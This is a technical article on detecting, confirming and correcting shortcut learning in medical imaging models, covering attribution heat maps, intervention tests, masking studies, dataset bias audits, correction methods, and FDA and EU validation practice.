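It is less certain that the shortcut maps mark what the model uses. The researchers covered the regions with the highest scores and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. For one kind of network on X-rays, covering shortcut regions based on the recurring patterns narrowed the gap by 5.9 percentage points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. On the bird images, covering shortcut regions widened the gap. The evidence for the task maps is stronger, because covering task regions usually reduced accuracy more than covering random ones.

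Like OSCAR, the method examines one named attribute at a time. The researchers suggest first using software to search for groups of images on which the model makes many errors, then testing attributes that might explain those groups. Someone still has to propose the attributes and interpret the patterns for each one.

### Shortcuts that form no separate group

A shortcut can be too rare for grouping to find. With 1,000 heat maps, SpRAy links each map to about seven others. If only five images contain a spurious feature, each of their maps can link to at most four others from those five, so at least three of its links go to maps of other images. The five maps cannot form a separate group, however similar they are. A feature on 3.3% of the images would appear on 33 of them, enough to form a group if their maps resemble each other.

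Rare features are easier to find in text than in images, because software can match a word across documents more easily than it can match a small mark across thousands of X-rays. In a set of 10,000 film reviews, a developer could average each word's attribution over all the reviews that contain it, then sort the words by their averages. "Movie" might appear in about 300 reviews, and a strongly positive average for such a neutral word would be suspicious.

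A group of similar heat maps also does not prove that the model uses what they highlight. For example, grouping the maps from the earlier watermark experiments could produce a convincing "watermark" group even for networks trained without watermarks.

A search for outliers will miss a very common shortcut. If a marker appears on nearly every positive image, the maps that highlight it form the main group. Unusual groups may also reflect valid signs of a rare form of the disease. Someone who knows the disease and the equipment should therefore look at examples from every group, starting with the largest.

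## How is a suspected shortcut confirmed and removed?

A heat map may suggest that a model uses a hospital's marker, but it can be wrong for any of the reasons given earlier. An *intervention test* checks the suggestion by changing the suspected feature alone and recording whether the model's output changes:

effect = f(image with the feature changed) − f(original image)

The result depends on the edit, not on whether an attribution method is right, and any edit can disturb a network. Covering a marker with a black patch, for example, also adds a black patch, which the network may never have seen. The test therefore needs a control that disturbs the image about as much without touching the feature, such as covering a random patch of the same size. If covering the marker lowers the pneumonia score by 0.30 on average and covering random patches lowers it by 0.05, the marker probably accounts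 for most of the change. The COVID-19 study used this kind of control for its marker swaps.

Developers should also test both removing the marker and adding it. Removing it from an image that also shows a lesion would make the capped model from earlier appear not to use the marker, but adding it to an image with neither feature would show that the model does.

### Covering the part that should matter

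A developer who doesn't suspect any particular feature can cover the part of the image that should matter and see whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They made five versions of the images and trained a separate set of models on each:

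- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the box around the lungs

The boxes control for the shape of the lungs, which disease can change. Blacking out the lungs along their outline leaves that shape visible, while a rectangle hides it.

Models given only images with the whole box around the lungs blacked out still did well, and their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of each image held more information than those three facts.

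This result shows that the surroundings can predict the label, but not that a model trained on full images uses them. To test this, the researchers ran the models trained on full images on the covered versions. For all five conditions, these models did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. That is stronger evidence of a shortcut, although lungs-only images also look very unlike the training images.

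Some valid evidence also lies outside the lungs. The heart remains visible when only the lungs are covered, and fluid can collect in the space around the lungs. To check how much a person could still diagnose, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 images to a radiology resident. The images with the lungs covered included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found only two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still in view. One reader and a few dozen images are a small sample, but the control is useful because it tests whether covering the lungs removed the medical evidence.

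### A glaucoma model that seemed sound

The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues used 1,345 photographs of the retina and covered or isolated the disc:

| Version used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, along its outline | 0.78 |
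| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc removed, along its outline | 0.58 |
| Box around the disc removed | 0.44 |

The models performed best when the disc was visible and near chance when it was not, as expected of models without a shortcut. SHAP also highlighted the disc, along with the edges of the eye.

However, the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors compare it with the size of the cup, a hollow inside the disc. The researchers therefore enlarged the visible area slightly, but only in the glaucoma images. For the models trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement tested raised the AUC to 1.0. These models ranked every glaucoma image above every healthy one because of a change that added no sign of disease.

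Neither the AUC table nor the heat map could have revealed that the models used disc size, because the models were using the correct region of the image. However, this finding applies to models trained on cut-out discs, and cutting out the disc makes its size conspicuous. A model trained on full photographs might use size much less.

### Sanity tests before validation

*Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) recommends running tests like these before formal validation, because data from other hospitals are expensive and should be reused sparingly. Its example is a model that detects pancreatic cancer on CT scans. The 82 scans of patients with a normal pancreas came from one public collection and the 82 scans of patients with pancreatic tumours came from another, the same design fault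 as in the early COVID-19 datasets.

The researchers trained a model on each of four versions of the scans. One version contained only noise. To make it, they subtracted each slice of a scan from the next to remove most of the anatomy, picked out small uniform patches from the result, and averaged them. The noise images had no recognisable organs but kept traces of the scanner and its settings.

| Version used for training and testing | AUC |
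|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Noise | 0.98 |

A model that detects pancreatic cancer should fail when the pancreas is removed from the scans, but this one did slightly better. Each test set had only 17 scans, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little. The model trained on whole scans also did very well on scans with the pancreas removed, which shows that it did not need the pancreas.

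Removing the pancreas has the same weakness as removing the lungs along their outline, because the hole may reveal the shape of a tumour. The noise images have no hole, so they are a good control for this. They show that the scanner's traces were enough to separate the two collections, but not that the whole-scan model used those traces. That model did much worse when tested on the noise images, perhaps because it had used another difference between the collections, or because the noise looked nothing like a scan.

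All four models did significantly worse on a separate set of 116 patients, half of them with cancer, all scanned on the same scanner model. The sanity tests had already detected signs of this problem using only the development data. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the tests can detect a problem but can't identify its cause. The public collections lacked many of the scanner settings needed to identify it here.

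### Realistic edits of X-rays

Black patches and noise look artificial, so a network's response to them can be hard to interpret. Image generators can make changes that look natural. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing generators to add a disease to a real chest X-ray from a short text instruction, and is designed to keep the patient's anatomy otherwise the same.

They used it to look for a shortcut that involves no marker or scanner. Many models predict several diseases at once, and sick patients often have more than one. A model might therefore learn that any visible disease makes every other disease more likely. If so, editing a healthy X-ray to show fluid in the lungs would raise the model's score for a hernia.

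This test depends on the quality of the edits, so two radiologists checked 800 of them. About 93% looked realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, because the tool added them less reliably.

They then edited X-rays that had no recorded disease and tested four published models. All four raised their scores for diseases that the edits had not added. One model, ElixrB, raised its scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 points.

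Some of these increases may be correct, because the images may really show a second disease. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images where the tool was asked for fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases. The test is more convincing for pairs such as fluid and hernia, where the radiologists rarely saw the second disease.

Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may contain changes that people cannot see. Both ElixrB and Ark+ tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the tool had added, which could be a response to traces the tool leaves in the image. A developer could check for this by running a healthy X-ray through the tool with an instruction that adds no disease. If the scores still rise, the editing itself is responsible.

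### Scoring within subgroups

If records show which patients have the suspected feature, a developer can test whether the model relies on it by scoring the model only on patients who share it. The feature can't help the model tell those patients apart, and the test doesn't require editing anything.

In the earlier table of 1,000 X-rays, 500 images had a marker. The marker rule gives all 500 the same answer, so its AUC within this group is 50%, the same as guessing. Its accuracy in the group is 90%, because 450 of the 500 images are positive. Subgroup tests should report either the AUC or separate accuracies for positives and negatives.

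Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* describes a University of Warwick study published in March 2026. The researchers used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers to examine models that predict a tumour's genetic and molecular features from microscope images. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in how the tumour repairs its DNA, so a model can score well at predicting BRAF mutations by recognising tissue that looks like MSI.

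When the researchers scored the models only on MSI-positive tumours, or only on high-grade breast cancers, performance fell substantially. A fall like this also needs a careful control, because small groups give noisier results and tumours of the same grade look more alike, so even a sound model may separate them less accurately. Scoring random groups of the same size shows how much of the fall could be due to chance, but it doesn't account for the cases being harder.

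The Warwick team also compared the models with a simple baseline, the tumour grade that a pathologist had already assigned. For some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. A hospital that already has the grade would gain little from such a model, even if its use of grade isn't considered a shortcut.

Running several kinds of test reduces the risk of being misled by one. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software toolkit for medical images, applies many detectors to a network's internal values. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of its twelve detectors flagged one, but seven or more never did so together. Requiring seven to agree can miss a weak shortcut, however, because only five detectors found one when it was planted in the data.

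### Ranking risky attributes before training

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they have a model at all. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a method called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It examines every attribute recorded with the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, and gives each one two scores:

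- *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label.
- *Detectability* measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image itself.

An attribute is risky if it scores high both on how well it predicts the label and on how well a network can recognise it in the image. A hospital code may predict the disease very well, but a network can't use it as a shortcut if nothing in the image reveals the hospital. An attribute the network can recognise isn't risky either if it doesn't help predict the label.

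A standard way to measure this kind of information is

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. For a marker on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, 0.47 bits remain, so the marker provides 0.53.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the task of separating malignant from benign conditions:

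| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could detect the original image size even though the researchers had resized and cropped all the photographs to the same dimensions. The original size depends on the camera and the clinic, which evidently leave other traces in the image.

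To estimate the possible damage, the researchers planted an artificial attribute, varied its utility, and measured how much performance fell in a model that relied on it. When the artificial attribute had the same utility as the three highest-ranked attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst-case estimate, and a real model might rely much less on the year of the photograph.

The method also works on tables and text. In records of intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff order a test can reveal how ill they think a patient is.

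G-AUDIT can find shortcuts that a heat map would probably miss, such as camera traces spread over the whole photograph. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reliably identified almost invisible planted artefacts in experiments with hundreds of trained models.

But G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that somebody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues argue that it would have found the watermarks and chest drains that earlier researchers discovered by hand, but this would require the dataset to have a column for them, and usually it would not. A heat map can draw attention to a copyright tag that nobody recorded. It also describes a particular model, whereas G-AUDIT describes what a model could learn from the data. Neither method can establish whether an attribute is spurious. For example, age has fairly high utility in the skin data, but it may be a good reason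 to suspect cancer.

### Changing the training data

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the most direct remedy is to make the feature useless for predicting the label. Collecting positives and negatives from the same hospitals does this, and it improved the COVID-19 models' scores on external data. If developers can't collect new data, they can rebalance the data they have.

Suppose the 1,000 X-rays from the earlier table are training data, with 50 exceptions in each class where marker and disease disagree. If the network sees each exception nine times as often as each other X-ray, all four combinations of marker and disease have equal weight, and the marker no longer predicts the disease.

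Müller and Berens tested rebalancing on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the spurious feature. The two matched in 95% of the training images. Compared with ordinary training, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 on test images where the correlation was reversed, and from 0.79 to 0.88 on the original test images.

They also tried *feature disentanglement*, which divides a network's internal values into one part for the disease and another for the spurious feature, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two. On the X-rays, one version did little by itself, with an AUC of 0.49 on the reversed images. Combining it with rebalancing raised this to 0.85, which is hardly better than rebalancing alone. The combination helped more on retinal scans with a planted filter pattern, where it scored 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing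 alone.

Rebalancing requires a label for the feature on every image and enough images that are exceptions to the shortcut. Repeating 50 of these images nine times does not provide the variety of 450 different patients, and a network can memorise the repeated images.

Generated images can supply more exceptions. Cooke and colleagues retrained a model on real X-rays together with edited copies that each had one added disease. Its AUC on held-out images was 0.90 for fluid in the lungs and 0.75 for pneumonia, compared with 0.77 and 0.68 for an existing model trained only on real images from the same collection. On Spanish X-rays, the retrained model did better on five of the six diseases and slightly worse on lung masses. The intervention test showed that it relied much less on other diseases. The test also showed that the model now tended to underestimate one disease when another was present,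 because each edited image had exactly one added disease.

Masking the feature is simpler, since a developer can black out the corner where the marker appears. Its main weakness, as the earlier cropping experiments showed, is that a network may use other shortcuts instead. The developer must also apply the same mask after release. When Sourget and colleagues tested their lungs-only models on full X-rays from another collection, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was 0.53, compared with 0.72 for models trained on full images. Part of that gap arises because the lungs-only models were trained without the rest of the chest. A product that relies on this kind of masking therefore needs software that finds the lungs reliably in every new image.

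### Penalising attribution during training

Attribution can also become part of training. The developer marks the pixels that should not matter, and the training procedure penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The best-known version comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues. Its main terms are:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σᵢ ( mᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ) / ∂xᵢ )²

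Here *mᵢ* is 1 for a pixel that should not matter and 0 for any other, and *pₖ* is the model's probability for class *k*. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary prediction error. The full version also includes a standard penalty on large weights.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the penalty applies directly to the score of the earlier additive model, lesion + 3 × marker. The gradient for the marker is 3, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 3², or 0.9. Reducing the marker's weight to 1 lowers the penalty to 0.1. Training will reduce the weight as long as this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the prediction loss. If λ is too small, the shortcut remains, and if λ is too large, the network may become worse at the task.

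Marking pixels doesn't work for a feature such as contrast, which has no location. A related method, *RR-ClArC*, penalises sensitivity to a direction inside the network instead. As Delzer and Bender explain, it starts from images with and without the feature and calculates the direction *v* in which their internal values differ. The penalty is then

(g · v)²

where *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the internal values. If moving in the marker's direction does not change the output, the penalty is zero.

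### Editing the trained model

A developer can also leave the network's original training alone and remove the feature from its internal values. *P-ClArC* adds a step between two layers that replaces the internal values *a* of every image with

a′ = a − (v · a) v + (v · z) v

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average of the internal values for images without the feature. Suppose an image has a value of 2 in the lesion direction and 5 in the marker direction, and images without markers average 0.5 in the marker direction. The edit changes the 5 to 0.5 and leaves the 2 alone. Later layers then receive the same marker value for every image. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, adjusting those later layers usually took one or two minutes.

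This edit also removes some information about lesions unless the lesion and marker directions are at right angles. It applies to every class, so it can do harm when a feature is spurious for one diagnosis but valid for another.

### Which corrections work when counterexamples are rare?

Delzer and Bender's study, from April 2026, compared these two methods with three others:

- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* edits each training image just enough to change the model's answer. If an expert says that the true class has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
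- *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set.
- *Group DRO* gives more weight during training to whichever group has the largest errors.

The first, like the penalty and the projection, uses an explanation of the model. The last two do not.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the problem hard. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 tuning images, and each group that went against the spurious correlation had only eight images in training and two in tuning. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of label and spurious feature, when the methods had correct group labels. The first four rows are datasets in which both classes had few exceptions to the correlation.

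| Task (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
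| Same, exceptions rare in one class only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The methods that used explanations generally did better. Training on edited images performed best on six of the nine datasets in the full study. On the second tissue dataset, though, neither the penalty nor the edited images helped, and retraining the last layer worked best.

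With only eight exceptions in each group, the methods that don't use explanations had little effect. The uncorrected networks had usually memorised those images and already classified them correctly, so giving them more weight hardly changed anything. In the follicle data, where every group had at least 93 training images, retraining the last layer came within about one percentage point of the best result. A developer with a reasonable number of exceptions may not need a more complicated method.

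The comparison also favoured the edited images because a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have, stood in for a human expert. Retraining the last layer was at a disadvantage because it used images the network had already seen, which its inventors advise against. None of the methods penalised attributions to marked pixels, so the study does not test the "right for the right reasons" loss itself.

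Choosing the settings was a problem for almost every method. With two tuning images in a group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time has a one in four chance of scoring 100%. This badly affected the penalty because its results changed sharply with small changes in the settings.

The penalty also depended on good group labels. When the researchers used SpRAy to find the groups, they could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. They did get usable labels for the follicle data, but there the penalty lowered average accuracy from the uncorrected model's 72.5% to 68.8%. The projection improved on the uncorrected model in every experiment, although often by less than the penalty did.

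Most of these methods cannot work if there are no exceptions at all. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which training on edited images still helped, because the editing creates the missing exceptions.

### Testing again after the correction

A penalty on attributions trains the network to produce a certain kind of heat map, but the network can sometimes do so while still relying on the shortcut.

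Suppose that, in the capped model's training data, every image with a marker also shows a lesion, and the developer labels the marker's pixels on those images. Because of saturation, the gradient for the marker is zero, so the penalty is zero too. The penalty therefore doesn't change the model during training, and a gradient map gives the marker no weight. An intervention test that adds a marker to a healthy image would reveal that the model still relies on the marker.

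Coarser heat maps can also miss a shortcut. In a deep convolutional network, each cell of the final grid can respond to areas of the image far outside that cell. A network could therefore detect a marker in the corner and carry that information into the cells over the lungs. Its heat map would then highlight the lungs even though its prediction depended on the marker.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to distinguish a classifier's heat maps from outlines of the lungs, then trains the classifier to produce heat maps that the second network classifies as outlines. One measure of success is how much of the heat map falls outside the lungs. Training directly reduces that figure, so a low value is weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using the background. The paper also measures how often predictions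 change when images undergo angle-based transformations, which is better evidence because it is based on the classifier's predictions rather than its heat maps.

After any correction, the developer should repeat the original intervention test with the same control, on images not used in the correction. If swapping the marker raised the score by 0.30 before the correction and random patches raised it by 0.05, the two increases should now be about equal. The broader tests are also worth repeating, because a network that can no longer use the marker may now rely on another shortcut, such as the shape of the shoulders.

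## Where does attribution fit in the validation of medical devices?

A developer who has corrected a shortcut needs new images to test the corrected model. Makers of medical devices can't use all their new images for this, because regulators expect them to withhold some from the development team until formal validation. Most attribution checks therefore belong earlier in development, when the team can still look at its data freely and change the model.

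### Intended use and risk analysis

Suppose a company is building a product that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. It starts by stating the intended use: who the patients are, who will read the output and what decision the output supports. The EU definition of intended use, which *How AI should be used in radiology* quotes, covers what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation.

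The team can list acceptable and suspect features before a model exists, when nobody has a reason to defend a particular model. The device's intended use helps determine whether a model may rely on features such as signs that an image came from a bedside scanner.

The suspect features belong in the *risk management file*, which records what could go wrong with a device and how the company controls it. The FDA points device makers to the general standard for such files, ISO 14971, and to AAMI CR34971, which applies that standard to machine learning. An entry for the hospital marker might describe how the model, because it relies on the marker, could give a low score to the X-ray of a pneumonia patient at a hospital that doesn't use the marker, so that treatment starts late. The control would be to train the model on data in which the marker doesn't predict the disease. A marker swap on the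 finished model would show whether the control worked.

A warning in the instructions is a weaker control. The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough by itself.

### From data collection to design freeze

During data collection, the team can train a pilot model on the first few thousand images. If its heat maps highlight one hospital's marker, the team can still collect more images of healthy patients from that hospital. G-AUDIT and the sanity tests described earlier are also useful here. The findings belong in the description of the data, where the FDA asks for the collection sites, the equipment and the known limitations.

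Training and tuning are the main stages for attribution. The team can make heat maps for each serious candidate model, group them, and run intervention tests on whatever looks suspicious. A useful record of each check would include:

- the model version, the attribution method and its settings, including any baseline
- which output the maps explain and how the team chose the images
- what the reviewers noticed, including when they noticed nothing
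- the intervention test that followed and the decision the team made

US developers have traditionally kept such records in a *design history file*. ISO 13485, the international standard behind the amended US quality rule, calls it a "design and development file". Without the third item, a later reader can't tell whether the team searched and found nothing or never searched.

At *design freeze*, the company fixes the model's weights, how images are prepared and the threshold for a positive result. Any later change has to go through a formal procedure, so this is the last good moment for an attribution check. The team should run the check on the complete software. For example, if the product masks markers in the images, a fault in the masking step could expose them to the model again.

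### Analytical and clinical validation

Validation of medical software commonly has two parts. *Analytical validation* checks whether the software turns its inputs into accurate and repeatable outputs. *Clinical validation* checks whether those outputs are useful for the intended patients. A 2017 FDA guidance explained both, but the agency withdrew it in January 2026, as Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports.

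Heat maps make poor acceptance criteria for either part. If a company promised that at least 80% of the attribution would fall inside the lungs, a model with a shortcut inside the lungs could pass, and one that correctly uses fluid around them could fail. Other overlap scores have the same problem. An intervention test is easier to turn into a criterion. The company could require that swapping markers changes the model's average score by no more than 0.02 beyond the effect of swapping random patches. This would fit into analytical validation, since the FDA asks companies to assess, where appropriate, how robust a model is to foreseeable changes in its input.

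Clinical validation of an imaging product often includes a *reader study*, which compares how well doctors do with and without the device. If the product shows attribution heat maps to doctors, the maps are part of the device and the company has to test how doctors use them, but heat maps that only developers see play no part in the study. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* recommends that products highlight the medical factors behind each result, provided this doesn't slow the doctor down.

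A company might deal with a shortcut by programming its software to reject images with troublesome annotations as "low quality", but this can distort the results. If the software rejects 100 of 1,000 images and classifies 810 of the other 900 correctly, its accuracy appears to be 90%. The FDA suggests also calculating a worst-case accuracy by counting every rejected image as a failure, which gives 81% here.

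### How looking at the test images spoils the test

Suppose the company makes heat maps for its held-out test set, finds that the model uses markers, retrains it, and tests the new version on the same images. The second result is no longer independent, even if no test image enters the training data.

Suppose the test images come from hospitals A, B and C, none of which supplied training data. At first, these are a reasonable sample of hospitals new to the model. The developers then study the heat maps and correct for the markers at all three. The test score rises because they have fixed the faults they could see at these hospitals, so it no longer indicates how the model will perform at hospital D, which uses a different marker that the model may still misread.

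Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model will pass by luck. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 85%, the test set has 400 images, and the model needs 87% to pass. A single test has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten retrained versions that are no better, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. Retrained versions usually share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 15%.

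The FDA objects to this practice in its 2025 draft. Companies should keep test data away from developers throughout development, write the test plan before starting the validation study, and not adjust the model in response to the results. They should also justify any repeated test. Developers may look at heat maps for the test images after recording the final result, for example to understand the errors. The result remains valid for the version they tested, but any later version needs new test data.

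### A separate audit set

The company can avoid the problem by setting aside a fourth group of patients for attribution checks. With 10,000 patients, the division might look like this:

| Set | Patients | Purpose | When developers may inspect heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6,000 | Set the model's internal numbers | Any time |
| Tuning | 1,000 | Choose between versions | Any time |
| Audit | 1,000 | Look for shortcuts and test corrections | Any time, in batches |
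| Held-out test | 2,000 | Measure the frozen model | Only after the final result |

The numbers are an illustration, and the FDA does not prescribe this split. It does ask companies to describe how they divided their development data, including any additional subsets, and what they used each one for. A company can report an audit set as one of these subsets.

Heat maps of training images can be useful too, but a network may have memorised those images, so the maps are a poor guide to how it handles new ones. Tuning images are better, although the team has already chosen the model because it did well on them. Audit images have influenced neither the weights nor the choice of version, at least in the first round.

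An audit set becomes less reliable with reuse, as a test set does, because each correction responds to the images that revealed the fault. The company can slow this by opening the set in batches and repeating the intervention test on the next batch after each correction. A batch of 250 patients, with one image each, has a 92% chance of including a marker that appears on 1% of images.

All images of one patient have to stay in the same set, because the model could otherwise recognise a patient from training. It also helps to record the scanner, hospital and visible devices for each image, and to include images in the audit set from a hospital that supplied no training data. The FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, so the test set needs images from hospitals not used in the other sets.

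A separate audit set leaves fewer patients for the test set, which makes performance estimates less precise. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and the model detects 85% of those cases, the detection rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with a test set of 3,000 patients. Moving 1,000 of them to the audit set raises the margin to about 5 points. That loss of precision is small for a common disease, but a company with a few hundred scans of a rare cancer may not have enough to set some aside.

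If formal validation reveals a shortcut, the company can move the used test images to the audit set and collect new ones for the next test. This is easier if the company plans for a reserve hospital at the start.

### What the FDA's draft guidance asks

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers what companies should submit when they want to sell an AI-enabled device. The FDA's website still labelled it a draft in mid-July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists the final version on the "B-list" of guidance that the agency intended to publish, as resources permitted, during the fiscal year that ended in September. Even final guidance is a recommendation, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law.

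In its draft, the FDA treats confounders as a serious problem. It gives the example of a dataset in which every diseased patient was imaged on the same instrument, or with a ruler in the picture. It also warns that spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify when the validation data contain the same confounders as the development data.

The FDA's remedies for spurious features rely on data and testing. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and it asks for separate results by patient group, hospital and equipment. These checks would have revealed that the earlier pneumonia model ranked patients partly by hospital. They might not reveal a shortcut that works at every site, such as the presence of a breathing tube.

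The draft mentions heat maps as something a product might show its users. The FDA says such displays can increase transparency and confidence, but poorly designed ones could "significantly mislead users", so companies should test them. The draft does not ask developers to use attribution to look for shortcuts, but a company can submit attribution results as supporting evidence, for example to explain why it considers a risk in its risk file to be under control.

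### Changes after release

A model that worked well at release can start to fail when a hospital buys new scanners or changes its routines. The FDA encourages companies to watch for such shifts. Attribution can help explain a drop in performance, for instance if heat maps start to highlight a label that the new scanner prints on every image.

Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. If the company adds data from a hospital that treats mostly severe cases, the new version may learn that hospital's marker. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a company describe certain future changes in its original application and make them without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*), and the National Law Review reports another final version in August 2025.

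A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. None of these has to include attribution, but in the second part a company could commit to repeating its heat-map review and marker swaps on every retrained version. It would also need to say where new test images will come from, because testing each annual update on the same images brings back the problem of repeated testing.

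*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such a plan in the public documents of only 16.7% (about 28) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

### International principles and European law

In 2021, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice, and an international version followed in 2025. The 2021 principles call for representative data and test sets independent of training sets. Principle 7 covers how well the human and the AI perform together, including whether people can interpret the model's output. Because this requirement is about users, a company could address it without making a heat map.

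In the EU, a medical device with AI has to satisfy two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software through general requirements for risk management, verification and validation, but has no rules specifically for AI. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent assessment body.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz et al., 2026) lists the parts of the AI Act that bear on trustworthiness. Article 10 covers data quality and bias detection, Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to understand and use the output, and Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. A spurious feature could cause problems under all three. But none of them mentions attribution, and a company might satisfy Article 13 with clear instructions and performance figures. The EU's draft rules for medicine manufacturing,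 by contrast, mention attribution.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on July 8, delayed the AI Act's duties for medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the start date for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. High-risk systems outside such products, for example in employment or education, have until December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

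The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help developers detect shortcuts that involve sensitive attributes. A developer can't compare a model's accuracy between ethnic groups, for example, without data on patients' ethnicity.

### How often do public documents mention explanations?

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. Salih and colleagues collected 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and searched them for evidence on six aspects of trustworthiness. They excluded 586 that contained nothing relevant and analysed the other 519. Only 18 described any method of explanation, usually a heat map, a highlighted region or another simple visualisation. That is 3.5% of the summaries analysed and 1.6% of all those collected. The proportion was zero in 2023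 and did not exceed 5.5% in any year.

Evidence of robustness was much more common, appearing in 57.6% of the 519 summaries. Salih and colleagues think this is because robustness is close to what regulators have always asked for and is easier to measure.

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, examined what users of 104 FDA-cleared imaging products see. The largest group of products gave no explanation, partly because 59% of all the products were triage software, which flags urgent scans so that a doctor reads them sooner but does not mark the location of a finding. Products that did offer an explanation usually showed a location, for example with a box or a heat map. Five products described findings in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar examples.

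These studies show little about how many companies use attribution during development. A box around a suspected tumour is often the product's main output, so it doesn't show whether the developers looked for shortcuts. A company may also have inspected thousands of heat maps and kept the results confidential. Salih and colleagues warn that missing evidence in a public summary does not prove that a company failed to do the work.

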